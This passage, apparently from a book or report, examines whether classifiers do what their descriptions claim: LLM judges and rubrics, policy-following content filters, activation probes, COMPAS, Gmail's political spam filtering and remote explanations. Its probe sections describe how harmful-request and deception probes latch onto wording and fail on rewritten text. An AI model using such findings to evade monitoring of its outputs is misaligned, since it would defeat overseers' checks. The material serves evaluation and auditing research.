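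A good fit doesn't prove that a judge follows its rubric either, because the judge might form an overall impression of an answer and then score every criterion to match. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays and found that scores given in a single reply shared a common impression. Asking for each score in a separate call halved this effect. Trained human graders show it too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models were worse. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, *rubric interference*, in which the verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the prompt. Feuer and colleagues collected all their scores in one reply. When they scored criteria separately, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models stayed largely the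 same. A tester who wants to know whether the criteria determine the verdict should get the scores from separate calls.

The share of variance explained also depends on the number of data points. For the benchmark's final rankings, the weighted sum explained 99.8 percent of the variance and the fuller formula 100 percent. Feuer and colleagues think this is because converting individual comparisons into ratings hides the judges' inconsistency. A simpler reason may be that the fuller formula has 21 adjustable numbers, while each set of models in the study has about a dozen members. If the regression used one rating per model, the fuller formula could have fitted any ratings perfectly.

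Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, use the same measure but interpret it more mildly, attributing such gaps generally to weaknesses in a benchmark's design rather than to haphazard failures of a particular judge. Because Feuer led both studies, the second is not an independent check of the first. Other researchers have tested judges by changing the rubric.

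### Changing the criteria and counting verdicts

This test doesn't rely on the judge's scores for each criterion. It has three steps:

1. Run the unchanged prompt twice and count the verdicts that differ, to measure random variation.
2. Reverse or delete a criterion, and count how many verdicts change among the answers for which it should matter.
3. Reorder, renumber or reword the criteria without changing their meaning, and count again.

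If the judge follows the rubric, many verdicts change in step 2, but no more change in step 3 than in step 1.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and it did badly at step 2. When they reversed a criterion and kept the answer, the judge reversed its verdict for 16.8 percent of answers from one model and 32.2 percent of answers from another. They also kept the criterion and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The verdicts changed as expected in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from a fair coin toss for each answer.

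Bagaria and colleagues expect a judge that responds to the criterion to reverse its verdict whenever the criterion is reversed. This is too strict, because an answer can fail both versions. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor". They checked the reversed criteria by hand, but some pairs of this kind may remain. They also write that model capacity is not the problem, but they tested only one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

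In the same study, classifiers trained on only the text of the criteria predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. As with classifiers that see only the hypothesis, this result doesn't show that the full judge ignores the answer. Most answers will fail a criterion that demands an exact dose, so the criterion's wording helps to predict the verdict even if the judge bases every verdict on the answer. The researchers ran the reversal experiments partly to rule out this kind of explanation.

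Newer judges responded much more reliably to simple checks. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models grade 72 reports on the security of simulated computer systems, 48 of which contained a planted flaw. With six hand-written checks, the models failed every flawed report. With four of the six they failed 74.0 percent, and with two, 52.1 percent. The share of correct reports that passed stayed at 95.8 percent throughout. Removing checks changed the verdicts on flawed reports, as it should if the models were following the rubric.

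A language model wrote another rubric with twelve checks, many of them for things the task had never required, such as advice on fixing the problem. Only 4.2 percent of correct reports passed. A developer who described this rubric as a test of whether reports were correct would be wrong, and if the judge applied the rubric faithfully, the fault would lie in the criteria.

Judges also respond to features of a rubric that should make no difference. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept the definition of each level, then converted the scores back. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the numbers produced at least as much disagreement with the original scores as simply repeating the original run, and the paper concludes that no judge was fully immune. GPT-4o-mini showed the largest effect on three benchmarks, although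 it had the best fit in the 2025 regression. A judge's verdict can therefore agree with its own scores even when those scores depend on how the developer numbered the scale.

### The standard that the rubric leaves out

A rubric may list every criterion without determining how good an answer must be to pass. Asgari and colleagues replaced specific, hand-written checks with a general scale from 1 to 5 and counted only a score of 5 as a pass. Claude Haiku 5.5 then passed 12.5 percent of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56.2 percent and Opus 5.5 passed 79.2 percent. With the hand-written checks, the three models' pass rates differed by only a few percentage points.

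They conclude that strictness comes mainly from the rubric and hardly at all from the judge. But their three judges came from one company, and other work found larger differences between judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether answers were accurate. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, while a more detailed prompt reduced it by 28.9 points. In Sunkavalli's study, 12 judges given the same rubric differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Severity also changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, by up to 133 points.

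A developer who replaces the model but keeps the prompt has a different classifier with the same description. Writing the criteria as specific yes-or-no checks seems to reduce this problem, because it leaves less open to interpretation.

Agreement between judges can't show that they apply a criterion correctly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared current judges with human ratings on seven sets of texts rated on graded scales. On every set, the judges agreed more with one another than with the people. For essays by language learners, the average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, where 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters had received different instructions, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may also have followed unwritten conventions. If so, the rubric didn't fully describe how people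 rated the texts, and the judges could have followed it correctly as written.

### Content filters with a written policy

Many content filters are language models that a developer has trained on examples labelled under one policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which applies its own list of harms unless an operator replaces that list in the prompt. An operator who replaces the list and tells users that the filter enforces the site's rules needs to know whether the filter follows the new list rather than the policy it was trained on.

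Withholding the written policy can test whether a classifier uses it, but a lack of change in the verdicts is hard to interpret. Suppose a site's rules and the filter's original policy disagree on 50 of 1,000 posts. A filter that ignored the site's rules and applied its original policy perfectly would still judge 95 percent of the posts correctly. The tester has to score those 50 posts separately, or write a policy that reverses the correct verdict on many more.

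Two benchmarks for image filters change the policy in this way. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs the same image with different rules, and reports that existing models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow the changed policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) scored models under five policies. These are some of its results:

| Model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Overall |
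|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 | 22.7 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 48.7 |
| The paper's own filter | 54.2 | 23.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 66.2 | 49.4 |

Llama Guard may give much the same verdicts whichever policy it receives, which would explain its scores, although problems with the prompt format could also produce scores of zero. The general model did better overall than all six existing filters in the comparison. Training on one policy may make a filter worse at following others, but these models also differ in size and design.

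*LPG* (2026) suggests that a text filter that writes free-form reasoning before its verdict tends to apply the written policy only superficially and rely instead on what it learned in safety training. The paper proposes a fixed sequence in which the filter analyses the intent of a message, selects the relevant rules and checks the message against each. The output includes the numbers of the violated rules, so a tester can delete the cited rule and see whether the filter still blocks the message.

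A filter that follows its policy still needs a cutoff. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes ShieldGemma as calculating the probability that a text violates the written policy and flagging the text at 0.5. The paper also notes that when a system returns scores and its operator sets the cutoff, outsiders can see the categories but not the cutoff. The paper examines reclaimed slurs, which are a good test of whether a filter follows its policy or reacts to single words. ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group.

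### Probes and surface wording

Some detectors use the model's activations instead of its written verdict. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations, for example to detect harmful requests or deceptive answers. Developers often describe a probe by the property it is meant to detect, but it may have learned a shortcut instead, such as wording typical of the harmful requests in its training data.

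In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained probes on the activations at the end of each request to separate a collection of harmful requests from a collection of ordinary ones. The probes correctly classified more than 98 percent of held-out requests from the same collections. Naive Bayes classifiers, which are related to Graham's spam filter and used only counts of words and short phrases, reached 84 to 100 percent, with most results above 95.

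This comparison doesn't show that the probes count words. It does show that the two collections differ so much in vocabulary that high accuracy on them is no evidence of anything deeper. The researchers therefore tried the probes on other texts:

| Texts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Held-out requests from the training collections | Above 98% |
| Ordinary requests from another collection | 79–95% |
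| Harmful requests from other collections | 0–43% |
| Harmless rewrites that keep the phrasing of harmful requests | 8–37% |
| The same rewrites after rephrasing | 83–100% |
| Harmless questions that contain alarming words | 20–60% |

For the rewrites, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content of each request but kept its grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled most of these texts harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the texts but kept their harmless meaning, the probes labelled most of them harmless. The last row includes questions such as how to "kill" a computer process.

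These results are strong signs that the probes responded to phrasing and vocabulary. But they may not apply to a probe trained on harmful and harmless requests with matching phrasing, because the harmful and ordinary requests here came from different collections. The spam and ham in the SpamBayes developers' first tests did too. Some of the rewrites were also unnatural because GPT-4o was instructed to choose similar-sounding words, so rephrasing may have helped partly by turning those rewrites into normal English.

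Wang and colleagues report the naive Bayes results only for the training collections. Results on the rewrites would have shown whether the probes make the same mistakes as this word-count classifier. If naive Bayes had labelled the rewrites harmless because the dangerous words were gone, the probes would have to be using something else, such as sentence patterns.

The language models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them whether a request was harmful. They classified 96.5 to 100 percent of requests correctly in each of the four collections tested. The probes' poor results therefore don't show that the models lack the information needed to recognise harmful requests.

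*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found no single direction in the activations that worked for all the kinds of deception it tested. Successful deception probes combined many cues, each too weak to be useful alone. Training on texts in varied styles raised performance on unseen styles by about 0.06, which suggests that the original probes relied partly on style. Removing the effect of the model's uncertainty about its next word lowered the AUC by at most 0.004, so the probes were not merely detecting that uncertainty.

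*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a probe design meant to reduce the influence of wording. The tester asks the model whether its last response was deceptive, fills in the answer "No" and gives the probe the activations at the end of that answer, so every example ends with the same text. The activations can still carry information about the earlier wording, so this design needs the same tests with rewritten texts.

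*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of training data or of the layer that supplied the activations. Selecting the best single probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while selecting the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the researchers selected the probes after seeing the results, though their experiments on artificial data suggest that similar gains are possible when the type is known in advance. A developer who calls such a probe a "deception detector" should specify the types of deception and the system prompt it worked with.

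## Testing a description when the model is secret

Wang and colleagues could test their probes on language models because they had access to the models' activations. People outside a company usually can't read a product's activations, weights or code, as HireVue's critics found. They can still test a description if they can see the product's inputs and outputs, either in records of past decisions or by submitting their own examples. Researchers have used records to study COMPAS, a secret score used in US criminal courts, and their own examples to study Gmail's spam filter.

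### The formula in the COMPAS guide

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its developer, Northpointe, does business as equivant and keeps the calculation secret. The system collects 137 items about a defendant through a questionnaire and combines some of them into subscales, such as history of violence. From these it calculates one raw score for the risk of any new crime and another for the risk of violent crime. It then converts each raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with scores from a local population.

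Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, took the formula for the violent score from equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019). The guide writes every weight as w, although the values may differ. With numbers added to tell them apart, the formula is:

raw score = (age × −w1) + (age at first arrest × −w2) + (history of violence × w3) + (vocation education × w4) + (history of noncompliance × w5)

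This formula is linear in age, so each extra year lowers the raw score by the same amount, whether the defendant is 20 or 60.

Rudin and colleagues found a way to test this without knowing any of the weights. Take a defendant who has never been arrested before and has the lowest possible value, say 0, on all three subscales. Age and age at first arrest are then the same number, and the formula becomes:

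lowest raw score = −(w1 + w2) × age

Nobody of the same age can score lower, because an earlier first arrest or any points on a subscale would raise the score. If the researchers plot everyone's raw score against age, the lowest scores at each age should therefore lie on a straight line. A computer program produces the scores, so apart from typing errors there is no random noise to bend the line.

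They used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had published, and added probation data from the county clerk. The lower edge of the plot was curved for both scores. Rudin and colleagues approximated it with straight segments:

| Score | Age | Change in raw score per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | Up to 21.77 | −0.205 |
| | 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 |
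| | 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 |
| | Above 47.91 | −0.026 |
| Any crime | Up to 33.27 | −0.056 |
| | 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 |
| | Above 49.82 | −0.021 |

On this estimate, an extra year of age lowers a 20-year-old's violent score almost eight times as much as a 50-year-old's. A straight line through the curve's values at ages 18 and 60 would put the lowest raw score for a 30-year-old 0.61 points too high, as much as the curve falls in almost nine years at that age. Rounded weights therefore cannot explain such a large gap between the formula and the data.

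The test assumes that, at most ages, at least one person in the data had the lowest value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could check only part of this assumption for the violent score. They had eight of the nine items for history of violence, three of the five for noncompliance and none of the twelve for vocation and education. They thought the assumption plausible because most items can take only a few values and the least risky answers seem fairly common.

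That assumption may be least safe for the vocation and education subscale. An 18-year-old has had little time to finish school or find steady work, so nearly all of the youngest defendants might have some points on it. The lower edge would then be too high at the youngest ages and fall steeply afterwards, even if the formula were linear. This could explain some of the steep slope below 22, but it is a less natural explanation for the bends at 34 and 48.

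Reading the curve as the effect of age also assumes that the inputs add up without affecting one another and that only the two ages can lower the score. Even then, the test can't show which age causes the bends, because the two ages are equal for the people on the edge. The fit uses only 92 people for the violent score and 100 for the general one. Rudin and colleagues call their curves a conjecture and acknowledge that only the developer has the information to verify them.

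### How a belief about age became a finding about race

ProPublica had used the same records to argue in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Part of its evidence was a logistic regression, which estimated how much each of several factors changed the odds of a higher COMPAS score. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for criminal history, later offences, age and gender.

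A regression adjusts for age only in the form that the analyst gives it. ProPublica sorted defendants into three broad age groups, which can make race appear to affect a score that depends only on age. Suppose that such a score falls by 0.056 points a year, as the general score seems to for younger people, and that the black defendants in one age group are all 28 and the white defendants all 33. The black defendants will score 0.28 points higher, and the regression will attribute the difference to race because it treats everyone in the group as equally old.

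Race was correlated with both age and criminal history in the Broward data. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. With their most accurate method, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506 for the general score and from 0.452 to 0.443 for the violent one. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

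Rudin and colleagues' argument is stronger as a criticism of ProPublica's regression than as evidence about COMPAS. As with the face in the interview model, the existing model may use an input even if a model refitted without it performs almost as well. Rudin and colleagues also had no data on vocation, education or substance abuse, and used race partly as a stand-in for those subscales because they expected it to be highly correlated with them. If that correlation is weak, the result provides little evidence about the subscales.

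ProPublica also made a comparison that does not depend on assumptions about the formula. It calculated how much a higher score raises the odds that a person will reoffend, and found a smaller increase for black defendants than for white ones. A mistake about age in the regression does not affect this result.

The critics also misdescribed a model. The abstract of an earlier version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) states that ProPublica assumed age had a linear effect, whereas the published article describes ProPublica's three age groups. ProPublica had published its code, so anyone could check which description was right.

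### The developer's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote their objection that the critics had treated a "clearly informal description" of the violent score as a complete technical one. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the guide was for practitioners and that discussing how the model transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope.

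Rudin and colleagues answered, "It is an equation!" They suggested that the correct version might replace age with f(age) and age at first arrest with g(age at first arrest), for secret functions f and g. They also took the reply as a sign that the model may indeed transform age, since the passage they quote is a defense of the guide's informality and not of its linear formula.

Rudin and colleagues have the stronger argument. The developers could have truthfully told practitioners, in an informal description, that younger defendants get higher scores. The formula also implies, wrongly, that every year of age counts the same, so someone who used it to judge how much of a score was due to a defendant's youth would get the wrong answer.

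Rudin and colleagues had calculated criminal history from charges, and found that the general COMPAS score depended on it surprisingly little. Northpointe, the developer, said that COMPAS counts arrests. When the researchers repeated the analysis with arrests, the scores showed a somewhat clearer lower edge, so their first result may have been due partly to using the wrong input. They had also found people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests, 40 charges and the lowest possible violent score. Without access to the model, they could not tell whether the cause was the formula, a typing error or a flaw in their own data.

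The number of inputs was also in dispute. A January 2018 article in *Science Advances* attributed 137 inputs to the risk model, and equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called this highly misleading. The company wrote that its risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items are "needs factors", which it does not use to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues, who had also described COMPAS as using up to 137 variables, agreed in their rejoinder that the violent score depends on at most 26 of them.

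Six and 26 can both be right if six is the number of terms in a formula and 26 is the number of questionnaire items used to calculate them. But the formula in the guide has five terms, so the company's count may be for a different score or version.

### Political mail in Gmail

Gmail's spam filter has no published formula to test. In 2025 Google said its filters "apply equally" to all senders regardless of political ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*. Benzinga's *Google's Gmail Faces Scrutiny* (2025) reports Google's position that spam detection uses objective signals, not political affiliation.

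This could mean that the filter does not receive the sender's party as an input, that it treats otherwise identical messages from both parties alike, or that the same share of each party's mail reaches the inbox. These are different claims, since a filter without that input could still block much more of one party's mail if recipients complained about that mail more often.

The share of mail that reaches the inbox is the easiest to measure. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, opened 102 accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and subscribed them to mail from 236 candidates in the 2020 US elections. In five months they collected 318,108 emails. In accounts the researchers left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6 percent of emails from the right as spam and 8.2 percent of those from the left. Outlook marked 75.4 percent of emails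 from the right as spam and 95.8 percent of those from the left. Yahoo also marked more of the left's mail as spam, by 14.2 percentage points.

The figures contradict any claim that Gmail delivered the same share of both sides' mail to these accounts. They don't show why the shares differed, because the two sides sent different emails. Iqbal and colleagues tried to account for this with propensity score matching. They used each email's measured properties to estimate how likely it was to come from the right, then paired emails from the two sides that had nearly the same estimate and dropped those without a close match. They matched one set of pairs on properties such as length, capitals, links and images, and six others on words typical of certain topics. In Gmail, the gap between the two sides' shares stayed above 40 percentage points in every set.

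Matching can remove only measured differences. The researchers did not match the senders, and knew only which server had sent each email. Four marketing companies carried more than 80 percent of the right's mail and four carried more than 80 percent of the left's, with only two companies in both groups. Iqbal and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that a filter would penalise mail for coming from such large companies. Even if they are right, a filter may also use a campaign's own sending habits, or how often other recipients have reported its mail.

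They also ran an experiment, in which they changed how some of the Gmail accounts treated political mail:

| What the researchers did | Left's mail marked as spam | Right's mail marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2% | 67.6% |
| Moved everything in the inbox to spam, five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Moved everything in spam to the inbox, five times | 0% | 5.3% |

Because the researchers chose which accounts got which treatment, this experiment is better evidence of a cause than the matching. It shows that Gmail relied heavily on what a user had done with earlier mail, although each treatment had only four Gmail accounts. Reading the emails made almost no difference. The experiment can't show how much other users' actions count, which one would need to know to explain the 67.6 percent in an untouched account. Iqbal and colleagues accept that the filters may have learned from voters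 who marked campaign mail as spam, but they also write that a sender's affiliation appears to play some role. The evidence supports that claim only if it means that outcomes differed by affiliation.

In January 2023, the Federal Election Commission rejected a Republican National Committee complaint that Google's filtering amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats. The commission observed that the study made no findings about the reasons for the difference, according to Ars Technica's *FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens "American freedoms"* (2025). The study's four authors were computer scientists at North Carolina State University. Krebs on Security (2025) wrongly attributes the study to political consultants and calls it debunked without offering evidence against its percentages.

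### The swapped links and what followed

In August 2025 the New York Post reported a more direct test by Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients. According to Ars Technica, the firm sent emails through Gmail that were identical except for the donation link, which went to either WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, or ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. The Post reported that Gmail flagged the emails with WinRed links but not those with ActBlue links, and that Google's support team had acknowledged treating WinRed links as suspicious.

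This is the same kind of test as swapping the year in a message to SpamBayes. If the result is sound, Gmail treats a message differently depending on which platform it links to. But a link to WinRed both indicates a party and carries WinRed's reputation as a source of mail, so changing the link changes both.

Krebs on Security reported that this reputation was poor. Companies that track spam keep spamtraps, which are email addresses never used to sign up for anything. Mail to a spamtrap suggests that the sender bought a list or collected addresses from websites. The Estonian company Koli-Lõks found that WinRed's emails hit its spamtraps far more often than ActBlue's did. The head of SURBL, a widely used blocklist of web domains found in unwanted mail, said that his data showed the same pattern and that a message's politics didn't affect whether a domain was listed.

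Targeted Victory worked for Republican campaigns and SURBL was defending its own list, so neither was neutral. But their accounts are compatible, since the WinRed version would do worse under either. To separate the effects of party and reputation, a tester would need links to Republican sites with clean records and Democratic sites with bad ones. If Gmail still blocked the Republican links, reputation could not explain it.

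After the press reports, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission sent a warning letter to the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, on 28 August 2025. *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025) cites the Post's story, public comments and the RNC's lawsuit, and states that partisan filtering may be an unfair or deceptive practice. It reports no test by the commission and makes no finding. Under the standard it sets out, deception requires a representation that is likely to mislead consumers, but the letter quotes no statement by Google about how the filter works, and a charge of deception would have to start with one.

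The RNC's suit did not settle the question either, because the court could decide the case without establishing what the filter computes. A federal appeals court ended the suit on 16 January 2026 (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, 2026). It held, among other things, that the RNC was not a Gmail user and that a duty of care towards senders could discourage useful filtering.

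Google then did something close to an ablation when it stopped using a spam blocklist on 15 September 2025, as Barrabi (2026) reports in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*. The Blaze's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026) identifies the list as SURBL and reports that the share of emails reaching the inbox then returned to normal. This fits the explanation that the list had caused much of the blocking. It is weaker evidence than a controlled test because WinRed's sending habits or other parts of the filter could have changed at the same time.

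Both articles report on a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, published in July 2026. In the eleven weeks before Google dropped the list, first-time donations through WinRed were 75 percent below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Earlier in 2025, they had fallen by 83 percent on Outlook alone. Ellis and Powell put the lost donations from both periods at $117 million. Google disputes their method, and The Blaze, although critical of Google, concedes that the study does not establish political bias as the cause. Donations measure the harm to a campaign but don't show which signals a filter uses. The simultaneous drop across all three services also fits a shared outside cause better than a decision inside Google.

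If the blocklist was the reason the filter blocked far more Republican fundraising mail, Google's statement about objective signals could still have been true. A fuller description would have mentioned that an outside list could affect the result.

Since 8 September 2026, mail from verified US political committees has bypassed Gmail's spam filter under Google's Verified Sender Program, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter*. According to The Blaze's *Gmail is about to fill your inbox with political spam* (2026), committees may not send unsolicited mail, and Google can suspend them if more than 0.3 percent of recipients mark their messages as spam over any 14 days. The rules apply to both parties, but it is no longer accurate to say that Gmail filters all senders equally. Anyone who repeated the 2020 study with verified senders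 would also be measuring this exemption, and would learn little about how the filter treats other political mail.

### Why a passed test does not prove a description

If swapping the links had made no difference, Google could have cited the result, but it would have covered only those two links, in those messages, on those days. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) shows that the difficulty is worse when the developer also supplies the explanations.

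"Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem" (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares a remote classifier to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for an illegal reason and gives them a legal one. Suppose the bouncer admits everyone under 60 but admits older people only if they are not in disguise. A disguised man of 62 is refused and told that the club does not admit people in disguise. He can confirm that he is in disguise and was refused, but he can't tell from this one exchange that his age mattered.

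A program can do the same in three steps:

1. It makes the decision with the real model, which uses the hidden input.
2. It finds a second model that does not use the hidden input but gives the same decision for this person.
3. It explains the second model's decision.

The second step is easy, because the tidier model only has to give the same decision as the real one for a single person. When there are two possible decisions, half of all models that ignore the hidden input meet this requirement. Le Merrer and Trédan also give a procedure for decision trees, which deletes every test of the hidden input and keeps the branch that applies to this person. They conclude that no single explanation can expose the deception.

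Comparing the explanations given to several people can show that a description is false. Suppose a developer says that a classifier decides who gets in using only age and disguise. If it rejects a disguised man of 49 but admits a disguised woman of 49, the reason given to the man was false. Two people form an incoherent pair if they are alike in every input the developer admits to using but get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan, who use this term, prove that a classifier has at least one incoherent pair if it uses a hidden input, and none if it doesn't. Finding one pair therefore refutes the description, but confirming it would require testing every possible input, which is impossible for most classifiers.

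They used data on 1,000 German bank customers to estimate how long the search might take. They trained 30 neural networks to predict credit risk and treated four inputs as hidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the customer was a foreigner. Then they gave each test customer another customer's values for these four inputs. The decision changed in only 4.25 percent of cases. When they swapped only sex and marital status, it changed in 0.27 percent.

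If every pair has a 4.25 percent chance of exposing the model, the number needed for a 99 percent chance of finding at least one is:

number of pairs = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.0425) = 107, rounded up

Le Merrer and Trédan report a higher figure, 160, perhaps because the rate varied considerably between networks. For sex and marital status alone, they report 2,555. A researcher with free access can easily send a few thousand queries, but a company can limit how many it accepts or recognise artificial customers. The calculation also assumes that the tester knows how often the hidden input matters. A model that uses the hidden input in one decision in a million would almost certainly pass a test with 2,555 pairs.

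The analysis also makes testing look easier than it is, because it assumes that explanations are complete, so that "because you are in disguise" means that everybody in disguise is refused. Real explanations are usually vaguer. A bouncer who said that the disguise "counted against" the man could admit the disguised woman without contradicting himself. An outside tester should therefore first ask the developer for a statement that a pair of cases could refute.

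A developer can produce these contradictions without being dishonest, by sincerely explaining its decisions through a simplified model. The COMPAS guide may be an example. Even when outside tests refute a description, they leave several possibilities for what the model computes. The curved edge in the Broward data is strong evidence against a linear formula, but many pairs of functions for the two ages would produce the same curve.

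### Access through courts and regulators

Someone with legal power over a developer can demand to see the model. Northpointe pointed out that the agencies using COMPAS already have full access to its variables and logic. Defendants do not have that access. According to Rudin and colleagues' rejoinder, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's challenge to COMPAS in *Loomis* (2016) and emphasised that the score was only advisory. Reports containing a score must warn the judge that the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors, so the judge knows no more about the calculation than the defendant does. Rudin and colleagues would rather use models simple enough for everyone to read, and they noted that by 2020 Northpointe was trying to publish its own under a patent.

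European law has gone further. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and another court asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to provide. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises its judgment of 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, which requires the company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

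Those two words rule out any explanation that fits the decision but comes from a different procedure, as the tidier model does, however convincing it is. The court added that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation, but that it might be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Such a statement is also easier to test. If the company tells a customer that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill, anyone who can run the model can check that in a minute.

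A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access to trade secrets altogether. This could let someone compare the model with the explanation, but the court or authority receives the information to weigh the company's interests against the customer's, not to audit the model. Whether it could make the comparison also depends on what the company hands over. A manual like the COMPAS guide would be another description, whereas a working copy of the program would let the authority change one input at a time and see what happens.

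The US rule on credit denials, whose official interpretation Shanklin and colleagues were still quoting in 2026, sets a similar standard of accuracy for a narrower kind of explanation. The lender's reasons must match the factors it scored, but it need not explain the whole procedure. It may also choose between the two methods of picking reasons described earlier. Suppose an applicant's points, and the averages for other applicants, are as follows:

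| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 10 | 20 |
| Average of applicants who barely passed | 25 | 30 |
| Average of all applicants | 28 | 45 |

The applicant is 15 points below the average for people who barely passed on income and 10 points below on payment history, so income is the main reason. Compared with the average for all applicants, the shortfalls are 18 and 25, which makes payment history the main reason. Both answers describe factors that the lender scored. If two similar applicants to different lenders get different reasons, both letters may be true. An applicant can't check the stated reason from the letter alone, because that requires the applicant's points, the averages and the method the lender chose.

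## What to do when description and classifier disagree

An applicant who obtained these figures and found her lender's stated reason false could not correct anything herself. The developer, or a body with power over it, has to change the description or the classifier, and it can easily change the wrong one. It is safest to proceed in this order:

1. Confirm the gap on a second dataset or with a second method.
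2. Decide whether the description or the classifier is at fault.
3. Choose a repair, and the test it will have to pass.

An apparent gap between the description and the classifier may come from the test itself. The critics of COMPAS, for example, at first counted charges instead of arrests. A second method is most useful for checking the gap if it can't fail in the same way as the first. If the gap was found by swapping an input, reading the weights, where possible, is a better next step than trying more swaps.

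To decide whether the description or the classifier is wrong, the developer has to ask what people use the classifier for. Graham's filter sorted mail well, so the mistake was calling its output a probability. With SpamAssassin's date rule, the mistake was in the rule itself, because its label described what the rule should have done in 2010.

| Repair | When it fits | What it costs | How to check it |
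|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the text | The classifier does its job, but not in the way described | A less attractive claim | Repeat the test that refuted the old text |
| Change the training data | The unwanted pattern comes from how people collected the data | New data, which may be expensive or unethical to collect | Test on data from another source |
| Remove an input | The classifier should not use it at all | Some accuracy, and other inputs may replace it | Look for the same pattern in related inputs |
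| Constrain an input | Experts know the direction of its effect | Some accuracy, especially if the experts are wrong | Raise the input on real cases and watch the score |
| Change the target | The classifier predicts something other than what people need | A new target with errors of its own | Compare people with equal scores on a separate outcome |
| Replace the model | Nobody can tell what else is wrong with it | Redevelopment, and sometimes accuracy | Run both models on the same cases |

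Correcting the description is the easiest repair, but a developer can misuse it by replacing a false claim with a vague one. The new description should be as easy to test as the old one. Removing an input from the classifier can also end a dispute without correcting the description, as happened when HireVue dropped facial analysis.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

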